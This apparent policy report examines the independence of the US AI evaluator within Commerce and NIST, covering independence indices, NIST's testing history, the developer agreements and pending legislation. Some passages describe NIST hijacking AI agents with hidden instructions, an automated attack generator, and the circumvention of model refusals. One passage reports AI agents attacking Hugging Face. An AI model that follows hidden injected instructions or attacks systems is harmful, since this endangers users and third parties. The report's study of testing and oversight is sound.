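Formal independence is the independence that laws and statutes grant on paper. Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, built an index of it from 21 indicators, each with a score from 0 to 1, in five groups:

| Dimension | Indicators | An answer that scores 1 | An answer that scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
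| Agency head | 6 | The term is longer than eight years | The appointer can dismiss the head at will |
| Management board | 6 | Members may hold no other government office | One or two ministers choose the members |
| Relations with government and parliament | 4 | Only a court can overturn the agency's decisions | The government can overturn them unconditionally |
| Money and organisation | 4 | The agency runs its own personnel policy | The government controls the budget |
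| Regulatory powers | 1 | The agency alone regulates the sector | The agency can only advise |

The score for each dimension is the average of its indicators, and the index is the average of the five dimensions:

I = (A + B + C + D + E) / 5

Suppose an evaluator scores 0 on every indicator. A new law gives its head a single seven-year term (0.8 for length and 1 for being non-renewable) and forbids dismissal over policy (0.67). The score for the head's dimension rises to 2.47 / 6, or 0.41, but the index rises by only 0.08. Giving the evaluator sole power to regulate AI would add 0.20 to the index, because that dimension has just one indicator.

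Gilardi chose equal weights for simplicity and admitted that any choice would be arbitrary. The choice matters a good deal for AI evaluators because the index mixes independence with power, so a body that can only advise can never score above 0.8, however free it is. Hanretty and Koop treated the scope of an agency's powers separately, which is more sensible here. In *Measuring the formal independence of regulatory agencies* (2012), they also criticised existing indices on several conceptual and methodological grounds, using data on 175 agencies.

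Gilardi's index also gives an agency a higher score if its money comes from outside the government, for example from fees on the firms it regulates. If AI developers paid for their own tests, the evaluator would score as more independent while becoming more dependent on the developers. The index has no indicator for who sets tasks, clears publications or negotiates access to products.

Gilardi applied the index to 33 regulators in seven West European countries. Scores ran from 0, where a ministry did the regulating itself, to 0.75 for the Belgian and Italian energy regulators. Regulators of markets such as energy and finance were more independent than regulators of food safety and medicines. Gilardi argued that this was because governments give up control when they need investors to trust their promises. AI evaluators are closer to food inspectors, because investors in AI companies don't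 obviously need the evaluator to be independent of the minister. Governments have therefore had less reason to grant that independence.

### Why practice differs from the law

Gilardi and Maggetti compared formal independence with independence in practice for 16 regulators and found no statistically significant relationship. Sweden's financial regulator had strong formal protection but little independence from politicians in practice, while Germany's was more independent than its statute provided for. They concluded that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

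Hanretty and Koop reached a somewhat more hopeful result with a larger sample of 87 regulators in 17 countries. They collected the careers of 321 chief executives and judged political dependence by how quickly chief executives were replaced and how often a new government brought a new one within six months. The raw correlation between formal and actual independence was 0.03. After they controlled for other differences between countries, formal independence had a modest positive effect, but the strength of the rule of law mattered far more.

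An agency's formal and actual independence can differ partly because ministers do not always use their legal powers. Hanretty and Koop pointed out that drafters in Commonwealth countries often give ministers broad powers meant for emergencies. Elsewhere, politicians may be used to ignoring inconvenient rules. An agency's reputation and allies can also protect it when its statute doesn't.

Ministers may also respond to an agency's legal protection by making more use of the powers they still have. Ennser-Jedenastik (2015), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, traced the party ties of about 700 senior appointees to more than 100 West European regulators. In the fifth of cases with the least formal independence, 14% of appointees had ties to a governing party, compared with 35% in the fifth with the most. The pattern held after adjustments for country, agency size and other factors.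 It is a correlation, and some of these posts may have been rewards for loyal party members, but it is consistent with ministers taking more care over appointments when they can no longer give orders. A government that protected its AI evaluator's budget and publications but let one minister choose the director might gain less independence than it hoped.

### What research on agency design finds

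The American political scientist David Lewis has studied which agencies get protection from the president and what happens to them. Lewis's 2004 paper followed 423 US agencies founded between 1946 and 1997, of which 250 had closed or changed fundamentally by the end. It looked at five protective features:

- creation by statute
- exemption from the president's power to reorganise agencies
- freedom from normal review by the White House budget office
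- fixed terms for leaders
- a requirement to include members of more than one party

Each feature was associated with a longer agency life, after adjustment for the agency's function and the politics of the time. By the paper's estimates, creation by statute lengthened an agency's expected life by about 60% and raised its chance of surviving 50 years by 20 to 30 percentage points. The evidence was weakest for fixed terms.

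An agency can survive without being free to report bad news. Lewis assumed that protected agencies make different decisions from other agencies, because no measure of policy existed to compare them. Berry and Gersen (2017), in *Agency Design and Political Control*, explained why this is hard to test. An agency's structure rarely changes, so studying one agency reveals little about the effect of structure. Comparing agencies is also hard, because there is no common scale for a clean-air rule and a merger decision. AI evaluators present the same difficulty, because each country has only one or two and there is no agreed measure of how frank a report is.

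Berry and Gersen got around the problem by studying how agencies distribute federal money, a task many of them share. They asked whether a congressional district's political connections affected how much it received, and whether this effect varied with the agency's design. Agencies with more political appointees in senior posts were more responsive to politics. This is better evidence that design affects behaviour than agency survival is, though awarding grants is very different from testing models.

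Protection also has several parts. Selin (2015) used 50 structural features of 321 US federal agencies to estimate their independence on two scales. One covers limits on who can become a senior decision-maker, and the other covers limits on political review of policy. An evaluator could score high on one scale and low on the other, for instance if an expert panel chose its director but the ministry had to approve every report.

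Legislatures decide how much protection to give agencies, and they do so for political reasons. Lewis argued in 2003 that Congress protects new agencies more when the opposing party holds the presidency. Two legal scholars challenged this in 2017, and Lewis then conceded in *Disentangling Whether Divided Government Increases the Probability of Insulation in Agency Design* that the earlier work had confused fixed terms with protection from dismissal. The new estimates still pointed towards more protection under divided government when the majority in Congress was large (around 60%), but they were too imprecise to rule out no effect for most of the design features.

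This research mainly concerns protection from presidents. It doesn't compare an agency in a commerce department with a similar one in a health department, so it cannot show how much the choice of ministry matters. It suggests that moving an agency out of a ministry altogether may not be enough to protect it. AEI's *The Sad Myth of Independent Agencies*, an opinion piece from an American think tank, described an order in which Trump told even formally independent agencies to align their priorities with the administration's.

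### Staff who avoid trouble

A lever can affect an evaluator's work even if nobody uses it. A researcher who knows that the minister will soon announce a large investment by an AI company may put off proposing a test of that company's safeguards. Because nobody interfered, the planning documents will show only that the team chose another worthwhile project.

Caution about angering the minister can suppress more work than the minister would have. Suppose a team values a project at 10 points and sees a 20% chance that it will anger the minister, in which case the team would lose funding worth 60 points. The expected loss is 12 points, more than the project is worth, so the team drops it. If the team makes the same calculation for five projects, it drops all five, although on average the minister would have objected to only one.

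Under Hanretty and Koop's strict definition of political independence, an agency is less independent if it takes politicians' preferences into account, even when nobody threatens it. But their measure couldn't distinguish a chief executive who lasted many years because the job was secure from one who lasted by never annoying a minister. They therefore looked at the 26 who had served 12 years or more. Eighteen led agencies where a new government had never brought a quick change at the top, and the biographies of the other eight did not suggest subservience. This is reassuring about the chief executives themselves, but biographies don't record which inquiries an agency decided not to open.

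Some anticipation is sensible, because an elected government is entitled to set priorities and a public body that ignored them would waste money. But an outsider who reads a reasonable work plan usually can't tell whether the body was following legitimate priorities or avoiding an argument.

### A checklist for the national cases

A lever can shape the work even when nobody uses it, so these questions are about who can use each one. That may be the parent minister, the head of government or both.

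1. **Legal basis:** Who can rewrite the evaluator's remit or close it without a vote in the legislature?
2. **Appointment and dismissal:** Who chooses the head, and can anyone remove the head or refuse a new term because of an unwelcome finding?
3. **Budget line:** Does the evaluator have its own line, how many years does it cover, and who can move the money elsewhere?
4. **Hiring and pay:** Who decides which specialists the evaluator may recruit and whether it can pay enough to get them?
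5. **Setting of tasks:** Who decides what the evaluator tests, and can the public read the instructions?
6. **Clearance of publications:** Who can delay, edit or stop a report?
7. **Agreements with developers:** Who negotiates access to models, and does the same office also seek investment from those developers?

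## NIST's voluntary-standards culture and the testing of frontier models

The Commerce Department oversees its AI evaluator mostly through NIST, so NIST's practices may matter as much as the department's priorities. NIST has spent more than a century helping companies agree on how to measure things, usually with their cooperation and mostly in public. Some of those practices are useful for testing an unreleased AI model, but others make it harder.

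### A laboratory with an economic mission

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, when American firms often had to send instruments to Europe for calibration. Its scientists maintain the national references for quantities such as mass and time. The agency also sells samples of known composition, including peanut butter that food laboratories use to check their equipment.

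A trade act of 1988 gave NIST its present name and made industrial competitiveness central to its purpose. Its mission is to promote American innovation and competitiveness by advancing measurement science, standards and technology. The AI evaluator therefore sits under two bodies that promote industry, NIST and the Department of Commerce.

NIST's AI work has a clear promotional side. In March 2026, NIST gave its outside advisory committee a list of the AI evaluator's five focus areas: the adoption of AI across the economy, an international environment that favours American AI, competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI, and its protection from adversaries (NIST, 2026). Finding dangers in American models was not one of the five, although staff presented tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers later in the same briefing. In August, NIST joined the Genesis Mission,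 a national programme to accelerate AI innovation, through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

NIST has almost no regulatory power. Some of its computer security standards bind federal agencies once the Commerce Secretary approves them, and since 2002 it has been able to subpoena evidence when it investigates building collapses. It has no similar power over AI developers.

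### How NIST writes a guideline

The AI Risk Management Framework is an example of NIST's usual method. Congress ordered it in a law that took effect on 1 January 2021 and gave NIST two years to produce it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | NIST asks the public what the framework should cover |
| October 2021 | First workshop |
| December 2021 | Concept paper, open for comment |
| March 2022 | First full draft and second workshop |
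| August 2022 | Second draft |
| October 2022 | Third workshop |
| 26 January 2023 | Version 1.0 |

More than 240 organisations sent NIST about 400 sets of comments on its AI Risk Management Framework. Participants didn't vote, and NIST's staff decided which suggestions to accept, but anybody could compare the drafts to see what had changed. This openness helps to explain why companies adopt documents that they are free to ignore. Legislators sometimes adopt them too. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, made compliance with the framework part of a possible legal defence.

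Under the framework, an organisation assigns responsibility for AI risks, identifies and measures them, and then manages them. The framework does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Leaving this open made it easier for hundreds of participants with different interests to agree, but it also means that a company could follow the framework carefully and still release a dangerous model.

Eighteen months was a reasonable pace for general advice on management but slow for the technology. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after the last workshop, and NIST did not publish its final companion guide to generative AI until July 2024.

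The process is also less insulated from politics than it looks. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST still listed the revision as future work in March 2026. The instruction came from the President's staff, so another department could have received the same one if it had written the framework.

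### How frontier testing differs

Frontier tests have to be much faster. The voluntary window in Trump's June 2026 order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before other partners get access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Each round of comments on drafts of the risk framework lasted about six weeks, longer than that window.

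Tests of frontier models also require more secrecy. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is as useful to an attacker as to the developer's engineers, so testers have good reason to withhold it for a while. They have less reason to withhold the method and the overall score. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not release the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). If NIST had written the framework in its usual way, outsiders would have seen at least one draft.

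People who write guidelines look for wording that most participants can accept, whereas safety testers look for something the developer missed. NIST's staff seem willing to test aggressively despite the agency's consensus culture. They built a replica of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of realistic files and tested whether hidden instructions could hijack an AI agent working there. They also built a system that generates attacks, keeps the ones that work best and varies them to find stronger ones. NIST reported that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand an attacker who adapts.

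NIST's dependence on the firm it is testing is harder to overcome. It can buy peanut butter in a shop, but it needs the developer to give it access to an unreleased model. Even for released models, the terms of service usually forbid attempts to defeat the safeguards, so testers need the developer to waive those terms.

The deepest difficulty may be the lack of agreed measures. NIST works best when people agree on what to measure and need a more accurate way to measure it. In AI, they often haven't agreed yet. Three of the evaluator's own staff, Keller, Steed and Bergman, wrote in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". One of their examples is a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on a model's accuracy on a set of maths problems. A claim about a model's ability to help build a weapon has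 the same weakness, and nobody can safely check it against the real outcome.

### Face recognition: naming the vendors

NIST's face recognition tests are the best evidence that a laboratory in the Commerce Department can embarrass companies. A vendor sends NIST compiled software, and NIST runs it on its own computers, using photographs the vendor never sees. The vendor agrees in advance to let NIST publish the results under the company's name.

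In December 2019 Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST published a study of how the accuracy of face recognition algorithms varied with race, sex and age. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, drawn from police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

The most serious finding concerned false positives, in which the software wrongly matches photographs of two different people. In one-to-one matching, which a phone or passport gate uses to confirm a user's identity, false positives were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Women generally had two to five times as many false positives as men.

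Some algorithms did far better than others. Several developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggested that the training data might explain part of the gap. Because NIST named the vendors, buyers could act on these differences.

Trump was president then too, and NIST was already in the Commerce Department, but NIST still published results that were awkward for American firms. This is strong evidence that a commerce ministry will not automatically suppress bad news about an industry.

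This was an unusually easy case, though. NIST knew whether two photographs showed the same person, so it could mark every answer right or wrong. Government agencies supplied the images, and publishing the error rates did little to help criminals. Many vendors also had a reason to risk a bad score, because they wanted a good one to show government customers. Even so, the tests were voluntary, and Amazon did not submit its software, although it was selling face recognition to police at the time.

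### Dual_EC_DRBG: trusting the NSA

NIST's worst failure of this kind came from its relationship with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating the random numbers that computers use to make encryption keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, was largely the NSA's work.

The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve on which one can add points together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out which number somebody used is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it does two things:

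output = the x-coordinate of sQ, with 16 bits removed

next secret number = the x-coordinate of sP

Suppose that whoever chose the points picked a number d and set P = dQ. An eavesdropper who knows d can take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and recover sQ. Multiplying by d then gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number, so the eavesdropper can predict all of its later output. P and Q look like any other pair of points to everyone else.

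The NSA supplied the points. In a 2004 email that NIST later released, a contractor who had worked on the method told NIST's John Kelsey that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating Q in a way outsiders could check. The contractor had not been allowed to discuss this publicly. NIST published the standard anyway. The standard let users generate their own points, but products had to use the supplied ones to get government certification.

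In August 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly how such a back door would work. NIST did not advise against using the method until September 2013, after newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden that described NSA efforts to weaken encryption standards. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept d, but an honest designer would have had little reason to refuse a checkable method.

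NIST's advisory committee asked a panel of outside experts to review the affair in 2014. The committee concluded that NIST could seek the NSA's advice but needed enough expertise of its own to assess that advice and reject it. The open process had helped by letting Shumow and Ferguson study the published formula, but it hadn't given anyone at NIST enough confidence or independence to act on what they found.

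The Commerce Department had no visible part in this. Moving NIST to another civilian ministry would have left it just as dependent on the NSA's cryptographers. AI testing could have the same weakness, because the AI evaluator also gets much of its knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks from security agencies. An outsider would find the weakness harder to detect this time if the test itself were classified.

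### The agreements with developers

The evaluator gets access to unreleased models through memoranda of understanding. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on how to assess and reduce the risks (ANSI, *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements*, 2024). They were not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024). A developer that disliked the tests could presumably stop providing access to its models, and the evaluator's main protection was that a public withdrawal would make the developer look bad.

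On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described testing before and after release, other research, and work in classified environments. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. This matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it if a thief or a clever user gets past the refusal. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

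The announcement also disclosed that earlier partnerships had new terms reflecting the AI Action Plan and directives from the Commerce Secretary. Reporters disagreed about which partnerships these were. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* described the three new deals as renegotiated. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* instead described the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that way. The second reading is more likely, since NIST had announced those partnerships in 2024.

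This is one of the clearest signs of a parent ministry using its control over an evaluator. The minister's priorities changed the terms on which the evaluator works with the companies it tests. The change was neither secret nor improper, and it may have improved access. But NIST did not explain what had changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the new terms helped or hurt the testers.

Face recognition vendors agree in advance that NIST will publish their scores. In the memoranda, NIST instead promises to share results confidentially so that developers can improve their safeguards. Confidentiality is sensible while a weakness remains unrepaired, and NIST may have to offer it to get access to the model at all. But it also leaves the public dependent on the good judgement of an evaluator and a company that both have reasons to stay on friendly terms.

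Industry groups welcomed the May agreements. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance called the evaluator the "right institutional home" for this work, Nextgov/FCW reported. Such goodwill helps a body that cannot demand access, but it is little indication of how rigorous the tests are.

The evaluator also chairs TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency taskforce set up in November 2024. Members lend specialists and equipment, develop tests together and jointly attack models in exercises to find their weaknesses. According to NIST, the subjects include nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities, and cyber, chemical and biological dangers.

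A nuclear laboratory can judge whether a model's answer about enrichment is useful, and the evaluator can judge whether the testers prompted the model properly. This division of labour works well as long as the chair can challenge what the other agencies say. Trump's June 2026 order shifted the balance by having the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency create a classified process for measuring cyber ability. It also lets the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, as the Office of Senator Budd (2026) pointed out in a letter asking the White House to keep the evaluator involved. After Dual_EC_DRBG, NIST's advisers had wanted it to be able to overrule the NSA's advice, but the NSA has the more senior role in this process.

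### What NIST's recent work does well

On 24 July 2026 another part of NIST started the AI Technology Evaluation, which closely resembles the face recognition tests. Organisations supply private datasets and tasks, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests on data the models have not seen. In its road map, NIST (2026) promised a public leaderboard giving each model's name, score and uncertainty. The programme began with results from one model on three tests, which covered quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

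NIST made this promise only weeks after officials had reportedly told its frontier evaluator to stop publishing findings. NIST evidently remained willing to publish some scores. It could still plan to report how well a named model reads genomic data, a subject with much less security and political risk than the model's ability to attack a network.

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark released on 28 October 2026, comes closer to testing dangerous capabilities. Scale AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI developers, created it under a research agreement with the evaluator, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. The 600 questions cover knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to synthesise a compound. The partners kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train models on them.

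Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Scale's researchers expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find them.

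NIST's statistical guidance helps in reading a result like this. In February 2026 it distinguished a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. The two can differ and need separate calculations, as ExecutiveGov reported. If the DualChem questions were a random sample of their field, a score of 50% would carry a margin of error for the wider field of about

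1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 600) = 0.04

or four percentage points either way. NIST's guidance recommends more elaborate models that can also account for differences between questions. This is unglamorous work that NIST does well, and it matters because a small lead on a benchmark can easily be luck.

The partnership also has a drawback, because Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. NIST's habit of working with industry gives the evaluator skills it would struggle to hire, but it can also mean that a test's builders have financial ties to the firms whose models they test.

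Testers try to measure uplift, the improvement a person gains from using a model, because accuracy on chemistry questions doesn't show whether the model would help somebody cause harm. The usual method is a randomised trial, in which some participants get the model and others work with ordinary tools such as a search engine. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

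A fourfold gain could mean an improvement from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%. In the same trial, models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices had not got the most out of them. The tasks were also computer-based, so success at them doesn't show that somebody could do the work in a laboratory. The methods for these trials are unsettled, and *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is about the problems of running them.

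NIST's process suits this problem. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the evaluator published a draft of its practices for measuring uplift on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February 2027 ("SI" is short for super intelligence). Ninety days is far too long to wait for a verdict on one model, but it is reasonable for advice on choosing participants or a comparison group, because that advice should remain useful after today's models are gone. NIST also took public comments on an earlier draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge", so NIST had good reason to ask outsiders what the draft had missed.

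NIST is well suited to developing these methods and running tests in which companies willingly compete, but not to deciding alone whether a model is too dangerous to release. It can't compel a company to cooperate and has little experience setting limits on risk. If a trial showed that a model doubles a novice's chance of completing a dangerous step, somebody would still have to decide whether that was too much. The June order assigned the Treasury and the security agencies one such decision, the level of cyber ability at which a model needs special treatment. The White House declared its testing framework finished in August, more than three months before NIST asked for comments on how to measure uplift.

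## Legal basis, money and staff of the US evaluator

No act of Congress requires the Commerce Department to have an AI evaluator. Gina Raimondo set one up in November 2023 under her existing authority over the department as Commerce Secretary. In June 2026 it still had no formal authorization from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Secretary or the President can therefore rename it, change its duties or abolish it without a vote in Congress.

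### Who can rename, redirect or close it

Both have used this power. Lutnick chose the evaluator's second name, and its third followed from Trump's "Super Intelligence" order, Executive Order 14434. Neither change required anyone to reconsider the evaluator's work. The order also reached well beyond the Commerce Department. NASA, for example, added a notice about it to Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), an explainer for the public.

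A Secretary can also share control of the centre. In about April 2026 Lutnick invited the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director to co-manage it, according to a report relayed by Reuters. He could do this by invitation because no statute put anyone in particular in charge.

Closing the centre would be almost as easy. The law gives NIST itself some AI duties, but a Secretary could assign that work to another NIST unit. Congress's appropriations subcommittees expect to be notified of reorganisations, but notifying them does not mean asking their permission. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* mentions a notice sent to them in April 2026 about a plan that mainly affected NIST's semiconductor offices. The submission's organisation charts include NIST's laboratories and even its workplace safety office, but not the AI centre.

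### What H.R. 9363 would put into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to establish the centre in law. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026) with three other Republicans and one Democrat. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0.

The 16 June draft of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* would require the Secretary to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST, giving the body its fourth name. The centre would measure the risks of AI systems and help companies and agencies exchange information about them. It would also have to "ensure continued leadership in the United States" in AI research, development and evaluation. This last duty is promotional, because the centre would fail at it if American AI fell behind, so Congress would be writing a combined mandate to measure risk and promote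 the industry into law.

The Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director. The draft calls for suitable experience but provides no fixed term, protection from dismissal or Senate vote. A Secretary could still remove a director over an unwelcome finding.

However, the director could send assessments to the National Security Council without going through the Secretary, and White House officials would have to include the director in any interagency process they convened on AI policy. This would make it harder for a Secretary to hide a finding from the President's staff, though the public might still never see it.

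The director could release any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", and would not have to release any. This is better than leaving the choice to the Secretary, but a director whom the Secretary can dismiss may not use that freedom much. The clause would also probably not prevent an order like the reported halt to publication in 2026.

Under H.R. 9363, information that developers share with the centre for its work would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the centre could not publish it without their consent. The 1996 aviation law instead lets the FAA's Administrator decide on disclosure.

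It isn't clear whether a test result would count as the developer's information. Suppose a company lends the centre an unreleased model, and the staff find that it gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent. Because the staff produced the finding, the director could call it an evaluation and publish it. The company could reply that describing the finding would reveal something about the model. A cautious government lawyer would probably advise asking for the company's consent.

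If the same staff downloaded an openly available Chinese model, they could publish every result, because no developer had shared anything with them. The consent clause would make it easier to publish unfavorable results about foreign models than about unreleased American ones, even if every official were impartial.

Under H.R. 9363, the centre would have no power to make or enforce rules, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information a developer shared to regulate the company's related activities. Companies will presumably share more if regulators cannot use the material against them. But a future AI regulator might have to ignore the centre's best evidence, whereas the dam-licensing commission had to heed the wildlife agencies.

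The draft would let the Secretary pay specialists up to the Vice President's salary, which is well above the normal civil service limit but far below what leading AI companies offer. It limits the Secretary to 15 appointments "under this subsection". The cap appears in the paragraph on specialists, and the sponsors seem to have meant it only for them. But the subsection also contains the Secretary's general power to appoint the centre's staff, so the cap, read literally, could limit the whole centre to 15 new employees.

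The draft authorises $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032, but the section on the centre would expire five years after becoming law. If the President signed the draft in December 2026, the section would expire in December 2031, early in the last fiscal year for which the draft authorises money. A Secretary could then keep the centre open by executive action, as now, or close it. The expiry date would therefore remove some of the durability that Lewis found in statutory agencies.

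The Secretary could also commission a study of moving the centre out of NIST, either into another Commerce agency or as an agency of its own within Commerce. If the Secretary did so, Congress would have to receive the study within 30 days. The draft does not ask for the study to consider any other department, so its sponsors evidently see the centre's rank within Commerce as open to debate, but not whether it belongs in the department.

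The draft would do most to change the centre's legal basis and rather little to loosen the Secretary's other levers:

| Lever | Late 2026 | Under the June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The Secretary or President can rename, redirect or close the centre | Only Congress can close it before the law expires |
| Head | The Secretary can appoint and dismiss | The same |
| Budget | A share of NIST's AI money | Up to $20 million a year, if Congress provides it |
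| Hiring | General federal rules | Up to 15 specialists on higher pay |
| Tasks | Set by executive direction | A list of duties in law, to which the director can add |
| Publication | No statutory rule specific to the centre | The director may publish, with developers' consent for their information |
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary, through a process that the director sets up |

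The Secretary would also have to send Congress an annual report on the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps. This would be an improvement because outsiders could compare the centre's stated priorities with what it did.

### What the committee changed

The committee adopted a substitute text from Obernolte in place of the June draft. According to the House Science Committee's own summary, the substitute made "conforming and technical changes". The draft needed some because it gave the centre one name in the main text and another in the table of contents, and it referred to an Under Secretary for Standards and Innovation, although the existing post is for Standards and Technology. If the summary is accurate, the clauses on publication, consent, hiring and expiry survived in substance.

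Members then added three tasks by voice vote: the centre would work on standards for AI agents, research how to explain the way AI systems reach their outputs, and assess AI systems that do AI research by themselves. The last task is welcome because the original list leaned heavily towards cybersecurity and weapons. Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, withdrew her proposal for child safety assessments.

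The committee's 29–0 vote showed broad agreement that the centre should exist, but there was much less agreement about its size, and the committee postponed the harder arguments about resources. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reported that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment. He also proposed lifting the cap on technical experts and withdrew that too. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill's progress.

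At the same session, the committee approved six more bills that would give NIST work on AI or data centres, including one for a voluntary programme to report flaws in AI systems.

### The larger bills

Obernolte had already proposed more money for the centre in a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. The draft would authorise $100 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2029, or $300 million in total, while H.R. 9363 would authorise $120 million over six years.

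The larger draft would also give the centre a role in compulsory oversight. Large developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the government. Licensed outside auditors would get access to company materials and report their audits to the centre, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The centre would then see evidence that companies had not volunteered, even if they declined its tests. This would probably strengthen the centre more than any change in its rank within Commerce. It would also give companies more reason to lobby the Secretary about the centre's work.

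Civil society groups and Democrats objected to the draft because it would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, while some Republicans thought its federal rules would hold back innovation. In July Trahan and Obernolte put several of the draft's safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). That bill would require risk disclosures, independent safety reviews and reports of dangerous incidents.

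Other members have included the centre in their own packages. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, put it at the front of the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), which appears to be H.R. 8516. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in February, also has a section on the centre. Support for a statute is therefore fairly broad, but it is spread over several bills whose other provisions differ.

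The committee vote was still the last recorded action on H.R. 9363 in early August, according to Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation. On 16 September, Trahan and nine other members from both parties urged House leaders to move AI bills quickly, after OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their letter called recent incidents "warning shots" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). As of 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

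In late November the centre's page at NIST still used the "Super Intelligence" name rather than the one in H.R. 9363, which fits the absence of a new law. Any of these bills that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### The money, year by year

A bill authorizing the centre would not fund its staff, even if it passed. In American law, an authorization establishes a programme and sets its funding ceiling, and a separate appropriation provides the money. Unusually, Congress has so far given the centre some money but no authorization of its own.

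The US evaluator began with a budget of $10 million in March 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki entry. For fiscal 2025, Congress mostly extended the previous year's funding. For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, negotiators directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* records that "up to $10,000,000" of that was to expand the work through the evaluator.

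The words "up to" set a maximum but no minimum, so Commerce could spend less on the centre without breaching that instruction. By comparison, Britain launched its institute's predecessor with £100 million in 2023, though this was not an annual budget.

For fiscal 2027, the administration proposed raising the centre's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The $11.0 million figure is slightly above the $10 million ceiling, and the presentation does not explain the difference. The $17 million increase equals the whole proposed increase for AI at NIST, so funding for the agency's other AI work would stay at $45 million and lose value to inflation.

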